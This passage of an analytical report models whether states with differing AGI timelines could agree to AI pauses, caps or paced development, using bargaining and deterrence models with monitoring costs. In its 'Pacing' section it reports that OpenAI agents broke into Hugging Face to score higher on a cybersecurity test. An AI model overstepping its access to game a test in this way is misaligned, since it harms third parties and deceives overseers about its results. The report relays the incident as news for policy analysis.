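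A pause in 2035 would look useless to A if nothing restrained AI before then, because by the scenario's estimate, unrestrained developers would have built superintelligence five years earlier. Plan A therefore also regulates AI development before the pause. The two governments would control the supply of chips and track 98.5 percent of them in audited sites. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the result a "verified slowdown"). The date of the pause is partly a policy choice, because if models improved too quickly, the governments could ration computing power so that genius-level AI didn't appear before they were ready to stop.

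They have much less control over whether AI reaches genius level by 2035. If B is right, it may still be far below that level then, and permitting more growth would not guarantee that it got there. B would then lose almost nothing for years under a pause tied to the level, as under a cap. A pause tied to the date would stop systems that B considers harmless. Negotiators would have to decide whether the level or the date takes precedence, and A and B would care about that decision for different reasons.

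Plan A's direct verification costs look small, which means a low v in the cap formula. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and says verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. But the plan is also meant to keep progress reversible if the deal breaks down. Each state might give its rival a kill switch for its own new data centers, or build them in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. A government could easily find either measure a heavier burden than paying for the hardware, especially if it sees no danger for twenty years.

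B also couldn't put off verification until the date it expects advanced AI. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes it would take about ten years for people to assemble enough computing power to escape tracking. If B expects advanced AI in twenty years, the chance to set up the cap would pass before B thought it was needed.

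### Pacing

In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began calling for slower development. OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

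Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposes, as a first step, that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states.

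Pacing is a form of delay without fixed dates. Amodei says it means only taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, not halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

A slowdown of this kind should cause smaller losses per year than a halt, but it may also improve safety less. Suppose its losses were a third of those from the pause in the model, and its benefit when it coincided with arrival was half as large. The critical median would rise from 11.6 to about 17 years, still a little below B's median of 20, so B would refuse. If the slowdown had the same losses but improved safety as much as a full pause, the critical median would be about 35 years, and B would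 accept.

The drawbacks of a delay also depend on what a government thinks it is giving up. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so for him a short timeline makes a delay more harmful as well as more valuable. He also expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead, and in his second essay he wants to keep export controls on China while the United States and China coordinate on safety. The Chinese government could see both the preserved lead and the export controls as drawbacks.

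### When extra time buys safety

Amodei thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little about AI's risks by studying them. They can learn much more from current models. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

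The pause formula relies on a similar idea, since it gives a state the benefit b only if the pause coincides with the period when transformative AI would have arrived. If safety research were equally useful at any time, a pause now would also help if transformative AI arrived in 2046, and B's long timeline would be a much weaker reason to refuse. B could reply, as Amodei did about 2023, that the systems that will matter don't exist yet.

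Extra time can also be useless to a state with a short timeline. Let q be the share of the benefit that the extra time delivers, so that the five-year pause is worth 68.5 × q − 30 to A. A gains from that pause only if q is above about 44 percent. Below 26 percent, A rejects a pause of any length, and at zero it loses 30 from the five-year pause, as B does. So a short timeline raises the value of a pause only to the extent that the time gained makes AI safer. In this model, a government that expects AI in three years and thinks alignment research will make no progress has no reason to accept a temporary halt.

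*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how long to wait before building superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom argues that for them, building it is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them, because people keep dying of disease and old age while they wait.

In the basic version, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which means a yearly death rate m0 of 1/40. A successful launch lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m1 = 1/1,400, so life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure is p0 today and falls at a rate s as safety research advances. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens after t years, are

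E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−st)) / m1

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

t* = (1/s) × ln [ p0 (m0 + s) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

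| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the model, a long wait before launch is best only if the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, more people die during the wait than the added safety saves, and if it is very fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. The exception is when catastrophe is almost certain and research can't make it less likely, in which case it is best never to launch.

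### A late, short pause

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers can study only AGI's predecessors until it exists, but then they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, slower for several more years, and very slow afterward. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months to a few years after AGI becomes possible, before deploying it widely. Sometimes it is best to speed up the arrival of AGI so that this period of rapid safety progress starts earlier.

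When the model includes safety tests, developers follow a rule instead of a fixed launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

A late pause appeals to A and B because its timing depends on when AGI arrives, not on anyone's forecast. Bostrom runs his model with AGI arriving immediately or after five, ten or 20 years, and short pauses do well across a wide range of cases. Two governments that agreed about the benefits of safety research could therefore want roughly the same pause after AGI, even if they expected AGI in different decades. In this report's terms, that is a cap followed by a short halt. An immediate pause would fall in the period when, on B's timeline, there was least to learn.

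Some reasons to wait longer are linked to timelines. If medicine found an effective treatment for aging without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay, and a longer delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still decades away. Two governments with identical timelines could also disagree solely because their populations differ, since people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch.

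### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

With safety improving by 5 percent a year, the formula puts the best launch date at a point when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 percent, a decision few governments would defend. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the result depends on leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be justified if they lowered the risk of extinction. Counting future generations would greatly increase the loss from a failed launch but not the deaths during a delay.

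Häggström also doubts that most people would trade a large risk of dying soon for a chance to live a thousand years. Bostrom tests a version of his model in which extra years matter less the more of them a person already has, and in that version the best waits are somewhat longer. Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's model doesn't account for consent, even with that adjustment, but a government that had to win elections would presumably give it some weight.

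These objections affect the recommended length of a pause more than its timing. If extinction matters far more than Bostrom assumes, the best pause is longer, but researchers may still learn the most per year once they can study the real system.

Scher and colleagues disagree about the timing and want AI development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. After that point, an agreement would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive inspections. An AI that could do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. There would also be more chips in more places for inspectors to find. If they are right, a late pause is harder to verify than an early one, and may not be enforceable at all.

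Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. B's officials could well react this way after five quiet years. He adds that during a halt, AI work might move into secret or military programs, and hardware and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the halt ends. He stresses that nobody fully controls the date and that his calculations are not a policy recommendation. For a close race between the United States and China, he does suggest that both suspend large training runs for a limited time when dangerous systems are about to appear, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers are idle. The inspectors' access would have to be arranged in advance, and B would have little reason to hurry to arrange it, because it expects nothing decisive until the 2040s.

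## When do two states' valuations leave no deal that both prefer?

At the values assumed so far, a five-year pause starting now is worth +38.5 to A and −14.1 to B. B will refuse it unless A adds something, and whether A can add enough depends on both numbers. Let V_A and V_B be what a set of terms is worth to each state, by its own beliefs and compared with having no deal. If the states can trade nothing except the AI terms themselves, those terms are in the zone only if

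V_A > 0 and V_B > 0

If they can also make side payments, and both value the payments equally, the requirement is weaker:

V_A + V_B > 0

If the two states' valuations of a deal sum to more than zero, the state that gains can compensate the state that loses. Without payments, B would not prefer the pause, because it loses 14.1 from it. But A gains 38.5, so the sum is +24.4, and any payment from A to B between 14.1 and 38.5 would leave both states better off by their own estimates, if governments could arrange it.

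### How far apart can the timelines be?

In this example, a state breaks even on the five-year pause if it sees a 30 percent chance that transformative AI would otherwise arrive in those five years. Without payments between the states, both prefer the pause only if each puts the chance above 30 percent. With payments, their two probabilities must add up to more than 60 percent. A puts the chance at 69 percent and B at 16 percent, for a total of 85 percent, so both can prefer the pause, but only if A pays B.

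If both states instead had a median eight years away, each would put the chance at 35 percent, expect to gain about 5.2 from the pause, and sign without payment. But their total gain would be only 10.3, less than half the total that A and B perceive. So a disagreement about timelines can leave no deal that both prefer when payments are impossible, even while it increases the total gain the states perceive.

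The total doesn't always grow, because it depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. Raising A's probability and lowering B's by the same number of points leaves the total unchanged. Two states that shared a median of 6.3 years would each be at 42 percent and would have the same total gain as A and B. The total is larger for A and B than for the pair at eight years because A's short timeline adds 34 points of probability, while B's long one removes only 19.

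Whether a deal exists therefore depends more on A's conviction than on B's doubt. Even if B were certain that nothing would happen within five years, it would lose only 30 from the pause, and A would gain enough to cover that. But if A's median were six years instead of three, A would gain 13.9, just short of B's loss of 14.1, and no payment could make both states prefer the pause.

A and B could still agree if much of the payment's value were lost in the transfer, as long as B received at least 37 percent of the value A gave up.

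The total of +24.4 combines A's gain on A's timeline with B's loss on B's timeline, so neither state expects it. On A's timeline, the pause is worth 38.5 to each state, or 77 in total, while on B's timeline each state loses 14.1. The +24.4 total determines whether the two would sign, but it doesn't show whether signing would be wise.

### Comparing different terms

The zone is empty only if every available set of terms fails, so ruling out one pause doesn't show that the zone is empty. The table shows whether terms that A and B have already valued meet both requirements.

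| Terms | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Deal without payments? | Deal with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year pause now | +38.5 | −14.1 | +24.4 | no | yes |
| Ten-year pause now | +30.1 | −30.7 | −0.6 | no | no |
| Cap, verification costs 10 | +6.4 | −1.8 | +4.6 | no | yes |
| Cap, verification costs 5 | +11.4 | +3.2 | +14.6 | yes | yes |
| Five-year delay from year nine, void once AI arrives | +4.8 | −10.3 | −5.5 | no | no |

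With cheap verification, both states would accept the cap without any payment, so their different timelines don't rule out a deal that both prefer. B would prefer the five-year pause to this cap if A paid B more than 17.3, and A would prefer the pause as long as it paid less than 27.1. Without payments, they would settle for the cap, even though they value it at 14.6 in total and the pause at 24.4.

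Payments also change which pause is best. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining theory, considers parties who value some resource linearly, meaning that each extra unit is worth the same to them however much they already have. The essay shows that if both parties hold enough of the resource, two standard solutions to bargaining problems lead to the same result, in which the parties choose the terms with the largest total gain and split that gain equally. For A and B, a pause of about four years gives the largest total gain, although A on its own would want nearly six. That pause is worth +36.3 to A and −11.1 to B, so if A paid B 23.7, each would gain 12.6.

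### Would both states keep the agreement?

These calculations leave out the commitment problem: each state might do even better by advancing in secret while the other paused.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring would remove this temptation and whether the states would pay for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents the result as a test that Plan A and any similar agreement must pass. The game has a leader and a follower six months behind. At a review date, each decides whether to pause or advance, and there are four possible payoffs for a country:

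| Payoff | What happens | Formula | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C) | Both countries pause | (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| Breakout (T) | This country advances and the other doesn't respond | (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Race (R) | Both countries advance | (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S) | This country pauses while the other advances | (1 − p1)Y − d | 0.6 |

In the baseline, the value of surviving is Y = 1 and the additional value of controlling advanced AI is Z = 4. A country's share of that control is χ = 0.5 if neither side breaks away. Developing AI costs c = 0.8 and pausing costs d = 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is p0 = 10 percent if neither country advances, p1 = 20 percent if one does, and p2 = 40 percent if both do.

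Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Monitoring changes the result by making a secret advance risky. Suppose inspectors detect secret programs at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has a *response window* of w months before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. The chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If the cheater is caught in time, the other country restarts its own program, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the cheated country gets a higher payoff from racing than from waiting.

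A country that cheats in the baseline is gambling between 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it. The gamble is no better than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of being caught is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. In general, the monitoring needed to deter a country is

m needed = (1/w) × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 detections a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program, and about two thirds of attempts to cheat would succeed. Deterrence requires only that cheating brings no gain on average. A government that wanted to be nearly sure of catching a cheater would need far more monitoring.

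Each country also has to pay for the inspections. If a unit of monitoring costs it η, the country gains from the agreement only if the total bill is smaller than the gain from cooperating instead of racing:

m affordable = (C − R) / η

The baseline sets η at 27, so each country will accept monitoring at a rate of up to 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 detections a month. Both countries face the same inspections, so an agreement can hold only if the higher of the rates they need is no more than the lower of the rates they will accept. At the start of the pause, the rate needed is 0.032, which is below 0.056, so the agreement can hold.

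Even then, it isn't certain to hold. If each country expects the other to cheat, cheating is still the best choice for both.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

The baseline agreement can last only until month 18.9, even if both countries comply and the technological gap between them doesn't change. Both keep installing computer chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up with the leader sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years.

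A shorter response window requires more frequent detections. With the baseline payoffs, both countries prefer a deal only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. By month 24, the countries would need 0.067 detections a month. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than accept that much monitoring.

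Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If restarting a halted program took two months, the agreement could last until month 10.9. If the agreement also committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verified this, it could last until month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost.

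The dates depend heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats a country as having lost its position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation behind the baseline, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

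Greater danger doesn't always help an agreement in this game, because a state that fears AI enough may find it hard to make a believable threat to race. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so it can't deter cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

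### Different estimates of the risk

Gan gives both countries the same three probabilities of catastrophe. States with different timelines would probably disagree on these probabilities, because a state that expects transformative AI in twenty years should see less danger in racing for the next three years than one that expects it sooner.

Call p2 − p0 the *added risk*, the extra chance of catastrophe that a state sees in a race compared with a mutual pause. It is 30 percentage points in the baseline, and an advance by one country alone accounts for a third of it. Suppose one state lowers its estimate of the added risk, keeps that one-third proportion, and changes nothing else. Its payoffs then give these results at the start of the pause:

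| Added risk | Monitoring needed per month | Monitoring affordable per month | Can the deal start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.032 | 0.056 | yes |
| 25 points | 0.038 | 0.050 | yes |
| 20 points | 0.045 | 0.044 | no |
| 10 points | 0.064 | 0.033 | no |

The deal fails once the less worried state puts the added risk below about 20 points. That state gains less from avoiding a race, so it will accept less monitoring. It is also more tempted to cheat, because it sees less danger in a secret advance. At 20 points, inspectors would need a 42 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time, up from 32 percent. The other state's greater fear doesn't help, because the less worried state determines both how much monitoring the agreement needs and how much is acceptable.

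A smaller difference shortens the deal. If the follower put the added risk at 25 points and the leader at 30, the agreement could last until about month 10 instead of month 18.9. If the follower put it at 30 and the leader at 25, the agreement could last until about month 16.

Suppose the added risk over a three-year pause is proportional to the chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time. A puts this chance at 50 percent and B at 10 percent. If A's added risk is the baseline 30 points, B's is about six, far too low for a deal. A could not reach a deal with any state whose median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was more than about five years away. Cheaper monitoring would help, but its cost would have to fall by about 60 percent before B could join.

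Side payments help less here than they did with the simple pause. Suppose the more worried state paid part of the other's monitoring bill when they signed. The less worried state would then be willing to sign if it put the added risk at 18 points or more, instead of 20. But it would keep the money whether or not it cheated, so its temptation to cheat would be as strong as before.

Holding the strategic stakes fixed is a simplification, because if B doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon, it should also see less value in controlling AI during the next three years. Suppose B's value for control fell in proportion to its risk estimate, from 4 to 0.8. B would then have no reason to cheat, since a breakout would be worth 0.78 and compliance 1.06. But it would also have little reason to restart its program after catching A cheating, because it would regain only 0.34 of strategic value and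 lose 0.64. The deal would still fail, but now because A would refuse it, expecting 3.2 from advancing alone and only 2.5 from a mutual pause.

That result depends partly on treating AI development as an expense. In Gan's game a country saves 0.6 by pausing, while in the earlier pause model it gives up economic gains. A state that profited from AI every year would be harder to persuade to pause than a country in Gan's game.

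### When both racing and restraint can last

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a related problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when two competing firms would slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty or inspectors. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g, which is below the firms' maximum. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed. *Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed g, which involves no risk.

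A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The reasoning is easiest to follow if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever AI is above the threshold. With a discount rate r and current profits set at 1, two evenly matched firms that start on the threshold expect

value of pacing forever = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

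value of racing forever = 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Racing is better if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra growth in profits that both firms get from moving at full speed. There is a higher cutoff at (1 − g)α. It applies to a leading firm whose rival will race whatever happens, so only the firm's own growth is at stake in its decision. The two cutoffs produce three cases:

| Hazard | What can last |
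|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

In the middle case, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one example, the leader earns 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races too, so it races. If the hazard is high, the leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even though its rival keeps racing. The table describes strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. If firms can also react to the past, they can sustain pacing in the middle case by threatening to race forever after any departure from it.

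Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard is the same for both firms, and they don't consider what happens if the firms disagree about it. Part of their reasoning still applies in that case. A firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so its decision to abandon pacing depends only on its own estimate of the hazard.

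With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If A estimates the hazard at 1.2 and B at 0.3, B will race. A can't make itself safe by slowing down, because the danger comes from whichever state is further ahead. If B's estimate were 0.7 instead, both states would prefer joint pacing to a joint race, so restraint looks possible, though B would still race if it expected A to. Restraint seems to depend less on whether the states agree on the hazard than on whether the less worried state's estimate is above the lower cutoff.

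Different timelines could also lead the states to disagree about how close AI is to the safety threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, both firms race while AI is below the threshold and slow down only when they reach it. Even if A and B accept this plan and value safety equally, A might think AI has already reached the threshold while B thinks it is fifteen years away. A would then want to slow down now, and B would see no reason to yet.

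Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms keep new models secret for a time before deploying them, one firm can race undetected and build a lead that its rival can't erase. In the middle case, pacing can be sustained only if the delay between developing and deploying a model is short enough.

### Races between players who agree about the danger

Players can also keep racing when they agree on everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which two countries race to deploy AGI although both expect to lose by it. They race because falling behind would be even worse than leading. According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work unless something changes these payoffs.

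In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two firms that watch each other's progress and can't restart once they stop. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped. It can then be rational for both to continue until disaster is certain, which can't happen if each sees the other's progress perfectly. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop immediately or continue to disaster.

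In these races, both players could be better off stopping together, so there may be a deal that both prefer. They fail to stop because neither can rely on the other to stop too.

### A race in which timelines matter

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In the paper's model, this depends mainly on how the harm from losing control of AI compares with the value of winning the race safely. The model gives thresholds for two evenly matched states that think the winner will take everything and have little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each will pause if its rival does too, provided the harm is at least 1.6 times the value of winning, and will pause even while its rival races if the harm is at least 8.9 times that value.

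A state that put the cost at 5 could therefore join a moratorium with a similar state, but would race against one that put it at 1. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as an objective fact that is the same for both states, and leave cases where states hold different beliefs about it to future work. They credit a RAND report with accounting for beliefs about AGI timelines.

In that report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Let W be the value of getting AGI first and L the value of getting it second. If only one country speeds up, the slower one has a chance x of still coming first, which is less than one half. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives. The net gain from speeding up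 alone is then

G = (0.5 − x)(W − L) − c

If G is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If G is negative, both can keep to the normal pace, as long as each expects the other to.

Timelines enter when the choice covers many rounds. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Until it does, a country earns N per round if both develop at the normal pace, or F if it alone speeds up. If each country chooses its pace once and keeps to it, cooperation holds when

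[a / (1 − a)] × G < N − F

A short timeline means a large a, which gives more weight to what happens when AGI arrives and less to earnings along the way. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely in any given round, if the countries also earn more at the normal pace in the meantime. They can then discourage cheating by threatening to speed up permanently in response. The threat is stronger when they expect many more rounds, because a cheater has more future earnings to lose.

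But a long timeline can also prevent cooperation. If each round is a year, A's chance of AGI is about 21 percent a year and B's is about 3 percent. Suppose first that AGI is so dangerous that G is −10, while speeding up earns a country 1 more per year until AGI arrives. A gives the danger a weight of 2.6, which exceeds the yearly gain of 1, so it keeps to the normal pace. B gives the danger a weight of only 0.35, so it speeds up.

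If both signs are reversed, G is +10 and a country that speeds up loses 1 per year. A speeds up to win the prize it expects soon, and B keeps to the normal pace. Two countries with the same timeline could cooperate in the dangerous case if their median was earlier than about seven years, and in the valuable-prize case if their median was later than that. A's and B's medians are on opposite sides of this threshold, so one of them breaks the cooperation in each case.

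Abraham and colleagues don't work through such a pair. Their two countries have the same information, the same perceptions and the same chance of AGI in each round. They list as a limitation that countries may draw different conclusions from the same information, which would change the payoffs and strategies.

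## Can each side expect to do better without a deal because of its timelines?

A state's timeline can also change which side it expects to win. If transformative AI arrives soon, the state that is ahead today will probably build it first. If it takes decades, the state that is behind has time to train researchers, build chip factories and catch up. So if the leader expects it soon and the follower expects it to take decades, both can expect to do well without a deal, even if they agree on how far apart they are now.

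### How timelines change the expected winner

Suppose state A leads, and both states agree that B would need five years to catch up. They also agree that A is certain to win if transformative AI arrives before then, and that each has an even chance if it arrives later. A thinks there is a 69 percent chance that it will arrive within five years, so A estimates its own chance of winning at 84 percent. B thinks there is only a 16 percent chance, so B estimates its own chance of winning at 42 percent. The two estimates add up to 126 percent, although only one state can win.

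| Leader's median | Follower's median | Leader's estimate of its own chance | Follower's estimate of its own chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 84% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 20 years | 20 years | 58% | 42% | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 20 years | 84% | 42% | 1.26 |
| 20 years | 3 years | 58% | 16% | 0.74 |

When the two sides' timelines match, their chances add up to one, whether the timelines are short or long. In the last row, the leader thinks it may lose its lead before the decisive moment, and the follower thinks the race will end before it catches up. This pessimism gives both more reason to want a settlement.

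More generally, let f be the follower's chance of winning once it has caught up. Let E_L and E_F be the chances that the leader and the follower each assign to an arrival before that point. Then

sum of the two chances = 1 + f × (E_L − E_F)

The sum also depends on the size of the lead. With the same two timelines and f at one half, it is only 1.09 if the follower needs one year to catch up, because neither state thinks AI is very likely to arrive in that year. It peaks at 1.30 if catching up takes about ten years. At fifty years it falls back to 1.09, because even B then expects AI to arrive before the follower catches up.

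The argument's weak point is its assumption that time helps the follower, which doesn't hold in Gan's simulation. There, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source disappears as the gap closes. Its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace, so it doesn't overtake a leader that keeps going at full speed. B's long timeline makes B optimistic only if it also expects to outgrow A in chips, electricity or talent.

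### When optimism leaves no settlement

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", a line that Fearon quotes. Donald Wittman pointed out in 1979 that two rival states' estimates of their own chances of victory need not add up to one.

Fearon's bargaining model turns this into a condition. Two states divide a prize worth 1. State A thinks it would win a fight with probability p, and B thinks it would win with probability r. Fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A then accepts nothing less than p − c_A, and B accepts nothing less than r − c_B. No division satisfies both if

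p + r − 1 > c_A + c_B

Some optimism therefore still leaves room for a deal. In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning would have to add up to more than 1.4 to eliminate the range of settlements. If they added up to 1.26, A would insist on at least $64 and B on at least $22, leaving $14 to bargain over, compared with $40 if they agreed about the odds. If the leader had the long timeline and the follower the short one, the range would grow to $62.

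In this condition, costs are measured relative to the value of the prize. A government that saw transformative AI as a contest for lasting control of the world would treat the ordinary costs of a race as small, so even a modest disagreement could leave no deal that both sides prefer. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals because, as Fearon notes, leaders who dislike gambling will settle for less than a fight is worth to them on average.

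### Fear of catastrophe and hope of winning

Unlike a war over territory, an AI race could end with both sides losing everything. Gan's game has payoffs for this, although in it the two countries agree on their shares of control in a race, and the shares sum to one. Suppose instead that each state has its own estimate of the share it would win, s_A and s_B, and that a deal could divide control in any proportion. Leave out monitoring costs and the temptation to cheat. A division that satisfies both states then exists if

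(1 − p0)(2Y + Z) − 2d ≥ (1 − p2)(2Y + (s_A + s_B)Z) − 2c

The left side is the two states' total payoff from a mutual pause, and the right side is their total expected payoff from a race. If both think that racing adds no risk (p0 and p2 are both 10 percent), the pause saves them only 1.2 in development costs, and the zone closes once their expected shares sum to more than about 1.33. The table shows how this limit rises with the added risk that both states see in a race.

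| Added risk from racing | Sum of expected shares at which the zone closes |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.33 |
| 5 points | 1.44 |
| 10 points | 1.56 |
| 20 points | 1.86 |
| 30 points (Gan's baseline) | 2.25 |

The shares that the two states expect can't sum to more than 2, the total if each were certain of taking everything. So no amount of optimism closes the zone at Gan's baseline risk, or whenever the added risk is above 24 points. With Gan's illustrative values, shared fear can outweigh mutual optimism.

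At 1.26, A and B would be just inside the limit even if neither saw any added risk. They would be outside it if both thought the follower would win more than 63 percent of the time after catching up.

A and B would probably not fear the race equally, because B expects little danger in the next few years. Suppose A puts the added risk at 30 points and B at six, the figures used earlier for a three-year pause. A would then accept any share of control above 31 percent, and B any share above 21 percent. A's fear alone leaves a wide range of divisions that both would accept, because A would take a smaller share to avoid the race. But such deals are possible only if states can divide control of advanced AI, and it is hard to imagine a treaty that gave one of them 60 percent. If the only deal on offer split control equally and neither state saw added risk, A would refuse, since it would expect 3.1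 from racing and 2.5 from the deal.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also finds that shared danger makes confidence less harmful. The 2025 paper examines agreements that computer chips would help enforce. It suggests that winning the race is worth at most about 1.5 times as much to a state as the cooperative outcome, because states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. In one of its cases, a state would need to put its odds of winning by defecting at 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, for defection to look rational. If both states believed this about themselves, the two probabilities would add up to at least 1.5.

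### When a pause only postpones the race

Optimism matters much less if the deal doesn't touch the prize. In Gan's original game, a pause preserves each country's share of control. A confident state expects to do just as well after the pause as it would have done in an immediate race, and it avoids some of the risk in the meantime. Its gain from cooperating is

(p2 − p0)(Y + sZ) + c − d

This rises with s, so the more a state expects to win, the more it has to lose from a catastrophe. A leader with a short timeline might therefore accept a halt that preserved its lead but refuse a cap, under which B could keep advancing until it reached the limit.

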